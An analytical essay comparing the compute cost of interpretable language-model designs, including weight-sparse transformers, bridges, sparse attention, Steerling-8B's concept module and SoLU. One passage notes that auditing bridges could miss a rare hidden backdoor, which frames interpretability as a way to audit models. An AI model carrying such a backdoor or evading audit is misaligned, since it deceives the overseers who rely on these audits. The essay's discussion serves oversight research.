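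One closed developer's lead over another is usually much shorter. In Epoch's data, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from February 2026 scores 156.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 from April scores 156.2, with error margins of several points. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, scores 158.2. A one-month lead offsets a multiplier of only 1.14. Such short leads are hard to reconcile with what Beren expected in 2023, that the race would settle into "a cosy and slow oligopoly". A few companies do dominate the frontier, but Epoch's index has risen more than twice as fast since the first reasoning models as it did for models without reasoning.

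Amodei argued that export controls on chips could give the United States a lead of one or two years over China, part of which it could "spend" on interpretability. A full year would cover a multiplier of 5, and two years would cover a multiplier of 25. But Epoch AI has measured an average lead of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. A single firm also could not use the whole national lead, because its American competitors would overtake it first.

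A firm can fall behind without losing all its customers. The firm in the invented example would accept being five months late if the delay cost it less than $350m a year, or 3.5% of its profit. A delay that long would probably cost it more if the product were a general-purpose assistant, whose users can switch within minutes. In a market where the law bars opaque systems, a rival's better opaque model can't take the firm's customers, so the firm could accept a much longer delay.

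## Weight-sparse transformers and their training cost

In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described transformers in which almost every weight is zero. A zero weight is equivalent to no connection, so a person can follow some behaviours from input to output. The models are small and predict only Python code, but they provide an estimate of the interpretability tax for unusually readable transformers.

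### How training removes most of the connections

The design follows GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons) process each token separately with rows of neurons. Most of the models had eight layers, a context of 256 tokens and a residual stream of 2,048 positions, called channels. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4-base and GPT-4o-base, generated the training text, which consisted of 10 billion tokens of deliberately simple Python and 25 billion tokens of more varied Python.

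After each training step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again, because the optimiser still calculates how every weight should change. Training begins with a fully connected network and removes connections gradually, usually over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Gao and colleagues also restricted the activations, so that about a quarter of them are nonzero at each point.

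The researchers deliberately left one part of the model dense, a table of how likely each token is to follow any given token. Anyone can read this table, and because the model has it, the sparse weights don't have to store these frequencies.

### Circuit size as the measure of interpretability

To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of code. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Another is to track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

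For each task, a pruning algorithm searches for the smallest circuit that can still perform it. A node in the circuit is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel, and an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The algorithm gives every node an on-off switch. Switching a node off fixes its activation at its average over the training text, so the node no longer carries information about the input. The algorithm then adjusts the switches to reduce both the number of active nodes and the loss on the task. The target loss is 0.15 nats, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

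The final score is the geometric mean of the number of edges per circuit across the tasks. Sparse models had circuits about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. When Gao and colleagues ran the reverse test, disabling only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

Comparing the two models' readability at equal loss is fair, but it doesn't show the interpretability tax. A dense model with the same loss costs far less to train and run.

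### From an opening quotation mark to a closing one

The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges. In a call to Python's print function with a double-quoted string, the tokeniser treats the opening bracket and the quotation mark after it as a single token.

1. In the first MLP layer, two neurons respond to this token. One is a quote detector, which is positive for both single and double marks. The other is a quote classifier, which is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
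2. A later attention head compares a query from the last token of the text with a key from each earlier token. It takes a weighted average of the values that the earlier tokens carry, with more weight where query and key match. Here the detector supplies the key and the classifier supplies the value. The query is practically constant, so the head always looks for an opening quotation mark and copies the classifier's value from it.
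3. A positive value makes a double closing mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single one more likely.

The circuit's components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. An auditor who understands the circuit therefore knows how the model closes strings, but not what the other 32 connections do.

Understanding a second circuit made it possible to predict the model's failures before seeing them, which is useful to an auditor and much better evidence of understanding than a circuit diagram. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and that a stray bracket in a comment would inflate it. Both changes fooled the full model. Dilution also fooled dense models of similar capability, which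 nobody had analyzed.

### Whether the small circuits are faithful

Pruning can also produce a circuit that the model doesn't use. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with models trained on simple English stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, only some did, and the reduction was smaller.

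Drori then invented a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The model had no reason to learn this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes.

Another test used sentences with two names, where the correct pronoun refers to the first. All the pruning examples paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. The full model cannot have relied on this shortcut, because it was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender. But pruning often produced circuits that used only the shortcut, and they got almost every same-gender sentence wrong. An auditor who trusted such a circuit would have described a rule that the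 model does not follow.

Drori switched nodes off by setting them to zero instead of to their average, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. The criticism also concerns the pruning algorithm, so sparse training itself could still be sound. But it does make circuit size a less reliable measure. The 16-fold ratio might hold under a stricter test, since both kinds of model were pruned the same way, but someone would have to check.

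### Reading one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoided pruning. They asked whether a short description can specify when a single weight matters across all the text a model handles, not only in one task.

Their pipeline removes one weight and records where the model's predictions change most. A language model sees these places and proposes up to 100 descriptions, each written as a small Python test such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". To score a description f, the pipeline removes the weight everywhere except where f holds and measures how much of the damage disappears:

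recovery(f) = 1 − (loss with the weight only where f holds − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss).

It then restores the weight only where f does not hold. A description passes if the first test recovers at least 75% of the damage, the second recovers at most 25%, and f holds at no more than half of all positions. To count as robust, the description also has to score reliably well on ten samples of text that the language model never saw.

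| Model | Type | Training text | Nonzero weights with a robust description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | sparse | Python | 15.0% |
| Drori | sparse | simple stories | 9.6% |
| Drori | dense | simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | dense | general text | 0.4% |

(The abstract's range of 12–31% for sparse models does not match these stricter rates.) The two story models are the best comparison because they share an architecture and training text. In that comparison, sparsity makes a weight about six times as likely to have a usable description.

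The absolute rates are low. Even in the best model, only 15% of the nonzero weights pass the test, although about a quarter of those with a large effect on the loss do. The pipeline probably misses some readable weights, because its Python tests can refer only to tokens and not to ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person". The rates also vary with the language model that writes the descriptions, by up to about 30 percentage points on the less strict measure, though the order of the four models stays the same.

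A description that passes gives an auditor only part of what they need. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that it covers when a weight matters but not what the weight computes.

### The frontier between capability and readability

The interpretability tax of sparse training depends on how many nonzero weights the developer keeps. Gao and colleagues varied this number and plotted pretraining loss against circuit size. When the total number of weights was fixed, models with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits and a higher loss. The best available combinations form a frontier, along which a developer can reduce circuit size or loss only by increasing the other.

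Gao and colleagues found that widening a model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved the whole frontier, with both lower loss and smaller circuits. If a matrix connects 1,000 channels to 1,000 neurons through 10,000 nonzero weights, each neuron has ten connections on average. Doubling the width without adding nonzero weights reduces that to five, which makes each neuron easier to read. With more neurons, fewer concepts have to share one, so superposition becomes less necessary. The loss can fall because every narrower model is equivalent to a wider one with unused neurons, so the subset inequality applies.

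But the compute depends on the total number of entries in the matrix, because current chips multiply nearly all of them, including the zeros. The wider matrix has four million entries instead of one million, so the developer gets a better model but uses four times the compute.

Widening the model is also not enough on its own, because Gao and colleagues found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters without losing readability. Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. This complicates the idea of a compute multiplier, since a developer who uses more compute to match a dense model's loss may end up with a less readable model than the one they started with.

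### What the figure of 100 to 1,000 times covers

People who discuss this experiment often quote a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in compute. The figure comes from the paper's limitations section, which says that sparse models need "vastly (100-1000x) more training and inference compute than dense models of comparable capability". It covers both training and running the model. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites it with the same scope.

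Gao and colleagues do not break the range down, and it applies to small models, so it is best read as a rough order of magnitude. If the range held at the frontier and training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the delay would be about three to four years. The inference cost could be even harder to accept, because a developer would pay a hundred times more for every answer.

Part of the cost is due to hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second in its matrix units, but only about 60 trillion in its other units. The matrix units need full blocks of neighbouring numbers. The other units can skip zeros, and Gao and colleagues found them faster than the matrix units once fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero. They also tried a compromise that the matrix units support, with at least two zeros in every group of four weights. This can at most double the speed,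 and the gain was usually smaller.

An invented example shows how much hardware could matter. Suppose a sparse model has a billion weights, a million of them nonzero, and performs as well as a dense model with five million weights. A chip that multiplies every zero would do 200 times as many multiplications per token as it would for the dense model. A chip that skipped all the zeros would do a fifth as many. If each operation on that second chip took 16 times as long, the sparse model would take about three times as long to run as the dense one. This ignores the time needed to fetch scattered weights from memory, which is a large part of the problem. Gao and colleagues think that even a chip built for sparse models could not match the density of ordinary chips, because it would need extra space for wires to connect any weight to any arithmetic unit.

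The rest of the cost comes from optimisation, and a chip that skipped zeros would not remove it:

- To decide which connections to bring back, the optimiser calculates a gradient (the direction in which a weight should change) for every weight, including the zeros.
- It also stores running averages of these gradients for every weight. Gao and colleagues tried keeping only the most important averages, and the models got worse.
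- The network is dense at the start and only gradually becomes sparse, so much of the run has little sparsity to exploit.
- Many neurons stop responding to anything during training, and the compute spent on them is wasted.
- The procedure probably doesn't search very well through the possible patterns of connections.

Some of this overhead looks reducible. For instance, the optimiser could update the pattern of connections only occasionally. Gao and colleagues see considerable room for improvement on both sides, but they expect that sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones.

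Nobody at OpenAI seems to think a product could bear this tax. In a post titled *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the researchers calls the training expense "a terrible cost" and the need to pretrain a special model a downside that the team accepts to get clean circuits. The paper proposes building readable models to study, up to about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. OpenAI's spending on these experiments is therefore evidence that it will pay for research, but little evidence of what it would give up in a model it sells.

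### Bridges to an existing dense model

A developer could keep the efficient dense model as the product and use a sparse one to explain it. For this purpose, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models together with bridges that translate between the two models' activations. A bridge comes before each attention and MLP layer. Its encoder converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and its decoder converts them back.

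The sparse model and the bridges train together. The sparse model still learns to predict text, and each bridge's translation has to match the other model's real activations. Training also includes hybrid runs, which start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other, and their predictions have to match the dense model's. With L layers there are 2^L ways to mix the two models, so training covers only the runs that cross once.

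In the main demonstration, Gao and colleagues used two four-layer models, one dense and one sparse, and found the channel in the sparse model that encodes the type of quotation mark. They gave both models a string in double quotes, calculated how the channel would change if the quotes were single, and applied that change to the dense model through the bridge. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. Doing the same with a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

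An audit of this kind can show that a certain pattern in the dense model influences a certain behaviour, but not that the dense model uses the same circuit as the sparse one. A dense model might compute the type of quotation mark in several overlapping ways, and shifting its activations in the right direction would still change the answer. Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense models have difficulty with the same tokens about as consistently as two dense models do. This is encouraging, but two models can have difficulty with the same tokens for different reasons.

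Rare behaviour, such as a hidden backdoor that an auditor would be looking for, is a more serious gap. The bridges learn from average performance on ordinary text, so a behaviour that occurs once in a billion tokens contributes almost nothing to their training. The sparse model could leave it out and still look like an accurate copy.

Like other post hoc methods, bridges do not affect the product's performance. The remaining cost is training a sparse model to match the dense one, which the auditor pays. Gao and colleagues consider a full explanation of a frontier model infeasible at present, and suggest training a bridged model only on a narrow, important subject, such as deception or refusals.

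### Adding sparsity after training

It takes less compute to start with a finished dense model and make part of it sparse. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) does this for attention. The method puts a gate between every pair of tokens in every attention head, and information can pass only if the gate is open. Further training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the loss below a target. The pressure to close gates increases when the loss is under the target and eases when it goes over.

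The sparse version of GPT-2 used 0.22% of its possible attention links, and that of OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, used 0.44%. The circuits that account for 90% of the behaviour on several test tasks had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer attention heads and 5 to 97 times fewer links between components than in the original models. Nine heads were enough for the sparse GPT-2 to copy a letter from earlier in a sequence, compared with 61 in the original.

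Draye and colleagues describe this as keeping the original performance, which is nearly true. They allowed the loss to rise to targets of 3.50 for GPT-2, from 3.48, and 2.29 for OLMo, from 2.25, and both models finished within 0.01 of their targets. With the exponent of 0.06 used earlier, these gaps correspond to compute multipliers of about 1.1 and 1.3, and even the larger one would put a developer only about two months behind. The multipliers don't include the extra training, but a light form of fine-tuning was enough for OLMo.

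The tax is so much lower partly because the method covers less of the model. It limits which tokens exchange information but leaves the MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of the weights in a standard transformer block, as dense as before. What a head does with the information it receives also remains as opaque as in an ordinary network.

In August 2026, Yan and colleagues published a method that replaces a dense weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices, W ≈ AB. A row of units sits between A and B, and each unit reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. An auditor can switch these units off one at a time.

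They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in the small version of GPT-2. The combined errors from the separate replacements raised the loss to 3.90, but fine-tuning the remaining weights lowered it to 3.44. A model trained to be sparse from the start, with the same number of nonzero weights, reached 3.45. The conversion used 20.6 million tokens, over 99% fewer than the 2.88 billion used for the sparse training. The converted model's circuits also held up on all four test tasks, whereas on two of them, disabling the circuit found in the model trained to be sparse made no difference or even improved performance.

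This saving applies to a much milder form of sparsity. Yan and colleagues kept about a third of the weights, whereas the sparsest OpenAI models kept a thousandth. They also tried the method on Qwen3.5-27B, a far larger model, but replaced only one matrix. The comparison is between two sparse models, so it shows that the method reaches a given level of readability more efficiently, but not how much performance GPT-2 lost in the conversion. A developer who ships the converted model accepts that loss. If the developer instead ships the original and uses the converted model only to explain it, the same problem arises as with bridges, because the two models are not quite the same.

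Ordinary models may also be easier to read than the case for sparse training assumes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al.) reports that circuits in ordinary language models can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with the features found by sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split activations into readable parts. If that holds for large models, an auditor could trace circuits in the original neurons without retraining the model.

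## Steerling-8B, a language model that predicts through named concepts

Steerling-8B adds a readable stage between the network's last layer and the choice of a token and leaves almost all the rest opaque, whereas sparse training constrains every connection. Guide Labs, a San Francisco start-up, released the model in February 2026. Madsen and colleagues at the company published a technical report in June, and the current version dates from August. They conclude that readability adds a small offset that stays fixed as models scale. If they are right, even a frontier developer could probably accept it.

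### Earlier concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck makes a model predict in two steps. Koh and colleagues proposed the original design for classifiers in 2020. In that design, the first part of the network scores the input on a list of concepts that people have defined, and the second part predicts the answer from those scores alone. A classifier for knee X-rays might score "bone spurs" and "narrowed joint", then grade the arthritis from those two scores. The model loses accuracy if the list leaves out a useful concept.

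Concept embedding models loosened the bottleneck in 2022 to recover accuracy. In 2024, Aya Abdelsalam Ismail and colleagues extended the idea to models that generate data, and added an unlabeled channel to hold whatever the named concepts missed. Ismail later led the design of Steerling's architecture. Backpack language models (2023) gave each word several readable "sense" vectors instead of named concepts. Madsen and colleagues say that all of these models were much smaller than Steerling and had far fewer concepts.

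### Labelling the training text

A model can only learn named concepts from labelled text, and nobody had labelled a whole pretraining corpus. Guide Labs did it mostly with other language models:

1. The team split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short chunks. An open model with 24 billion parameters, Mistral-Small, gave each chunk about 10 to 15 free-form tags. For example, it tagged a passage about a video game with "gaming", "Pokemon" and "random-generation".
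2. A clustering algorithm grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters. The team discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones, had Mistral-Small name the rest and merged near-duplicates. This left more than 33,000 concepts.
3. A smaller model with 0.6 billion parameters learned to assign these concepts to any text. The team ran it over the full corpus of 1.5 trillion tokens.

The concept names are fairly good. Nine annotators saw only the words most strongly associated with each of 100 concepts. They rated the words as a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and as incoherent in 17%. On 34 of the concepts, people scored the machine-written names higher than names written by other people, at 3.98 against 3.50 out of 5.

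The labels on individual passages are less precise. A language model rated the smaller model's labels an average of 2.94 on a five-point relevance scale, where 2 means weakly present and 3 means moderately present.

Most of the concepts are topics, and 38% fall under science. Only about eight of the 33,732 labels concern alignment. An auditor can therefore learn a lot about a passage's subject, but much less about what the model is doing with the passage.

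### How a score splits into concepts

The last layer of a transformer produces a hidden state for each position, which in Steerling is a list of 4,096 numbers. An output layer turns this list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. Steerling's concept module sits between the two and divides the hidden state h into three channels:

h = known + unknown + residual.

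- The known channel has 33,732 labelled concepts. Each has its own direction in the 4,096-dimensional space, and the module gives each an activation between 0 and 1. The channel is the sum of the directions, weighted by their activations.
- The unknown channel works the same way with 101,196 concepts that have no labels. The model develops them during training.
- The residual is whatever remains after subtracting the other two.

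The output layer only multiplies and adds, so each token's score is the exact sum of contributions from the same parts. A concept contributes its activation times the match between its direction and the token. In the finished base model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts are active at each position.

Suppose the text so far is "The judge set", and the model is scoring the token "bail". All the numbers here are invented:

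| Part | Activation | Match with "bail" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known: criminal court procedure | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Known: news reporting | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Known: baking | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Unknown concept 40,212 | 0.9 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Unknown concept 7,305 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Residual | | | 1.0 |
| Total score | | | 8.0 |

Known concepts contribute 2.0 to the score, unknown concepts 5.0 and the residual 1.0. An auditor can say exactly how much "criminal court procedure" raised the score, which is impossible with an ordinary hidden state.

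Training has to make the channels useful as well as exact. One extra objective trains the known channel to detect the labelled concepts in each chunk, another trains the unknown channel to reproduce what the labels leave out, and a third discourages the two channels from carrying the same information. Early in training, the module often uses the true labels instead of its own predictions, so the output layer doesn't learn from a channel that is still unreliable.

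The residual is the exact remainder, so the three parts add up to the original hidden state. In normal use, the residual lets through everything the concepts miss. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* therefore overstates the constraint when it describes the module as a bottleneck that "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". Randomly removing the residual during training (at a rate of 10%, later 30%) discourages the model from relying on it but doesn't prevent it from doing so.

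### The scaling study

To measure the tax, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models. Two are autoregressive and generate text from left to right. The other two are diffusion models like Steerling, which fill in masked tokens in blocks of 64. One family of each type has the concept module and the other does not, but their data and design are otherwise the same.

For each family, they chose four compute budgets and trained models of four to six sizes at each. They found the best size for each budget and fitted a power law to the four lowest losses. They estimated the limiting loss, or floor, with a separate fit to all the models.

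| Family | Loss exponent (90% interval) | Limiting loss in nats (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.857 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Autoregressive with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.193 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.658 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.942 (0.14 to 2.47) |

On both backbones, the loss falls faster with compute when the model has the concept module. Taken at face value, this means the tax shrinks as compute grows. With exponents of 0.060 without the module and 0.070 with it, each thousandfold increase in compute would cut the compute multiplier to about 37% of its previous value, and eventually the readable model would need less compute than the baseline to reach the same loss.

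The limiting losses are a reason not to take the fits literally. A limit of 1.857 nats corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability of about 16%, and a limit of 1.193 nats to about 30%, but a concept module can't make English text nearly twice as predictable. The intervals are also so wide that the fits barely constrain either limit.

The range of compute is also narrower than the three orders of magnitude Madsen and colleagues describe. The budgets in their appendix run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations, a range of about 50-fold. The budgets for models with and without concepts overlap only between about 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰.

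### Whether the offset is small and fixed

The steeper curve probably comes from a handicap on the smallest models. Every model has the same library of concepts, whatever its size, so the module overwhelms a small backbone and hardly matters to a large one. The parameter shares below come from the paper's model sizes, and the compute shares follow from its formula for training compute:

| Backbone parameters | Module's share of all parameters | Module's share of training compute |
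|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 89% | 66% |
| 200 million | 38% | 24% |
| 800 million | 18% | 13% |
| 3 billion | 7% | 6% |
| 8 billion | 4% | 3% |

A small concept model uses much of its compute on the concept module, so its loss is high for its total compute. As the models grow, the module's share shrinks and the loss catches up, which looks like faster improvement. Madsen and colleagues give the same explanation and say the fitted exponents are probably steeper than the true long-run rate. A concept library that grew with the model would have given a cleaner comparison.

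The paper's term "fixed offset" is also confusing. It refers to a shift in the exponents, by 0.010 for the autoregressive pair and 0.019 for the diffusion pair. The compute multiplier stays constant only when the exponents are equal, so this shift means the tax changes.

At least one of the shifts seems too large to call "small". Adding the module to the autoregressive model raises the exponent for the best model size from 0.528 to 0.621. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, the best size would grow about 73-fold instead of 38-fold, and a larger model costs more to run. The higher exponent could be another effect of the oversized module.

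The gap in loss between paired models at equal compute would be the most useful number, because it converts directly into a compute multiplier. Madsen and colleagues plot the losses but tabulate only exponents and limits, which aren't enough to calculate the gap. At 8 billion parameters, the extra arithmetic is only about 3%, so the interpretability tax could well be small. But the extra objectives might also make the backbone worse at predicting text, or the labels might help it learn, because they contain information from larger language models.

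The paper does not compare Steerling with an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same data without the module. That comparison would largely settle the matter. Pretraining Steerling took about 161,000 GPU-hours, so repeating it would cost about $320,000 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. That is a lot for a start-up, but little compared with what a developer would risk by adopting the design without knowing the result.

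Madsen and colleagues tested whether results from the small concept models predict the large one's loss. The joint fit predicted 2.61 nats, and Steerling reached 2.72. This is decent evidence that the design scales predictably, but it compares concept models only with other concept models. The error of 0.11 nats also equals roughly a doubling of compute, so a twofold compute tax could easily go undetected.

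### The comparison with other models

Without a matched control, the case for a low tax at full scale rests on comparisons with other developers' models. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the release announcement, said that its performance was within range of models trained on two to seven times more data. The later paper says that Steerling comes within about 10% of open models that used 2 to 16 times more compute. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks for the base models and on six for the versions trained to follow instructions:

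| Model | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not reported |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling is about 11% behind the average of the six other base models, which is 57.8. Two of those models, LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek, score lower than Steerling and must be the ones the paper elsewhere describes as trained at comparable budgets. Steerling is 17% behind the average of the other four. After instruction tuning, it is 26% behind the average of the five models with scores.

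None of these percentages measures the interpretability tax, because the models also differ in compute, training data and architecture. Steerling was trained with less compute, which explains some of its shortfall, but its recent, carefully filtered web text probably made up for part of that. LLaDA, the only other diffusion model in the table, scores ten points higher as a base model.

Mistakes during training also lowered Steerling's scores. The masking schedule became too aggressive in the second half of pretraining, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by about a quarter from its peak. The data also contained too little mathematics and code. A second, shorter stage of training raised MMLU from about 30% to 46% and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 14% to 44%. An ordinary diffusion model with the same schedule and data might have had the same problems,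 but a developer who chooses an unfamiliar design should expect some such mistakes, and they are part of the interpretability tax, at least for the first few models.

### What the labels cost

The paper's formula for training compute includes the backbone and the concept module but leaves out the labelling, so the compute for that has to be estimated. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a labeller with 0.6 billion parameters needs about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations to process 1.5 trillion tokens, or about 2% of the 7.6 × 10²² operations used to train Steerling. Mistral-Small would add about another 3% if it processed 1,000 tokens, including instructions and answers, for each of the 44 million tagged chunks.

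Adding the module's own 3% brings the measurable extra compute to about 8%. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the rate used earlier, this would delay a developer by less than three weeks. The 8% is a lower limit because it excludes any harm from the extra objectives and the staff time needed to build the labelling system.

The compute needed for labelling depends on the amount of text and the size of the labeller, so it becomes smaller relative to training compute as models get larger. In the scaling study, labelling a token takes about half as much compute as training the 200-million-parameter backbone on it. But every model in the study used the same labels, and a developer who trains several models on one corpus could also label it just once.

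### How much the concepts cover

Madsen and colleagues measure how much of a prediction passes through the concepts. They sum the absolute contributions that the known and unknown channels make to the chosen token's score, then divide by the same sum with the residual included. The ratio is 0.876 for the Steerling base model and 0.893 for the instruction-tuned version. In the invented "bail" example, it is (2 + 5)/(2 + 5 + 1), or 0.875.

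This figure combines the named concepts, which people can read, with the channel that has no labels. In the invented example, the named concepts account for only a quarter of the total. A real model could reach 0.876 with almost any split between the two, so an auditor who needs reasons in words would want the share from named concepts alone.

People can still investigate the unknown channel afterwards. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports finding thousands of new concepts in the model, including British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" across six languages. However, this is post hoc interpretation of unlabeled features, which the design was supposed to replace.

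A small residual, which nobody can read, can also decide which token the model chooses, even when concepts account for most of each score. Suppose the token "terms" gets 2.2 from the known channel, 5.1 from the unknown one and 0.2 from the residual, for a total of 7.5. "Bail" gets 7.0 from the two concept channels and 1.0 from the residual, for a total of 8.0. The model chooses "bail", but without the residual it would choose "terms" by 7.3 to 7.0.

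When Guide Labs removed the residual from a test model with 1.5 billion parameters, so that each prediction passed entirely through the two concept channels, performance dropped sharply. Accuracy on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible of four continuations, fell from about 36% to 31%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance. This may be the paper's clearest evidence that readability reduces performance. Guide Labs avoided the loss by keeping the residual and accepting lower coverage.

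Larger models might rely less on the residual. In the scaling study, the concepts' share of predictions rose with compute, and a simple curve fitted to the diffusion models approaches 100%. A second curve, which treats model size and data separately, fits the results much better but levels off at about 86%. Steerling is already slightly above that level, so neither curve gives a reliable forecast.

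These figures describe only the last step of the computation. The 32 layers that produce the hidden state are as opaque as those of any other model, and they contain most of the parameters. The module can show that "criminal court procedure" raised the score of "bail", but not how the earlier layers identified the text as being about a court. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim to make the whole model understandable. Steerling's coverage, defined as a share of the whole model's computation, is therefore far below 0.876.

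### Whether the named concepts mean what they say

The numbers in the split are exact, but their labels may be inaccurate. A channel labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender, which Madsen and colleagues call concept leakage. The explanation would then mislead a bank or employer checking for discrimination.

The split also depends on which combination of concepts the module uses to represent the hidden state, since many combinations add up to the same state. About 135,000 concept directions have to overlap in a space of 4,096 dimensions, although Madsen and colleagues say that giving every concept its own direction sidesteps superposition. The training objectives make a sensible combination more likely but do not guarantee one.

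Some evidence suggests that the concept names are roughly right. A language model rated how well a sample of concepts matched the tokens each one promotes most, and the average score was 3.77 out of 5. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that this match improves mainly with more training data, while detecting the concepts and keeping the known and unknown channels separate improve mainly with model size. Steerling scored 1.55 on separation, where lower is better. The company says this was better than predicted, which is true of the simple curve's prediction of 2.16 but not of the better-fitting curve's prediction of 0.62. The score worsened to 2.86 after instruction tuning.

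A forum post titled *Steerling-8B* raises a more basic worry that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. The architecture partly addresses this because the known channel is part of the score. But the residual and the unknown channel could still largely determine the model's decisions, as the example with "terms" shows.

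Steering is a more direct test. Guide Labs adds a concept's direction to the hidden states while the model writes, and a language model scores from 0 to 2 how strongly the concept appears in the text. Before the second stage of training, the average score was 0.03 without steering and 1.07 with it, so the directions do affect the text. However, about a third of the less frequent concepts never became active, no matter how strongly they were steered.

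The team then trained the model to respond to such steering, and the average rose to 1.25. On a combined measure of concept and text quality, the retrained model scored 1.148, compared with 1.156 for the earlier model when the prompt described the concept. The results show that the concepts can control the output, which may be useful in a product. They are weaker evidence that the model relies on the same concepts when nobody is steering it, especially after it has trained on the steering task.

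### Who has checked the results

Guide Labs has a commercial interest in a low interpretability tax. In *Interpretable Intelligence*, its chief executive, Adebayo (2024), described the company's purpose as building models designed to be auditable and steerable, and the company offers Steerling to users through a product called Clarity. The Steerling paper still describes in some detail the failed steering and the damage from the masking schedule and from removing the residual.

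There seems to be little independent evidence so far. Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?* describes an outside developer running the model on a small local computer, which doesn't test the scaling claims. The article also says that Guide Labs raised $9 million in seed funding, so some investors are willing to fund readable models. But Guide Labs did not have to give up a stronger opaque product to sell this one, so its choice is weak evidence of what an established developer would accept.

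Outsiders can examine the released model, for instance by measuring the known channel's share of each score or how often removing the residual changes the chosen token. Repeating the scaling study would be much harder, because the software Guide Labs released with the model does not include the training code.

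## Replacing single parts of a model

A developer can also replace one part of a transformer with a more readable one. Several such designs perform about as well as ordinary models in tests, which suggests an interpretability tax close to zero, although the unreadable computation may only have moved to another part of the model. The best-documented example is SoLU, the activation function that makes neurons compete.

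### SoLU and the step that rescued its performance

In an ordinary language model, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to reduce this at Anthropic by replacing the function that each MLP layer applies to its neurons. The usual function treats every neuron separately. SoLU multiplies each neuron's input by a share that depends on all the others:

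SoLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ).

Strong neurons suppress weak ones, so the inputs (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature that sits on one neuron, (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, but a feature spread evenly over four, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. This creates pressure during training to give each important feature its own neuron.

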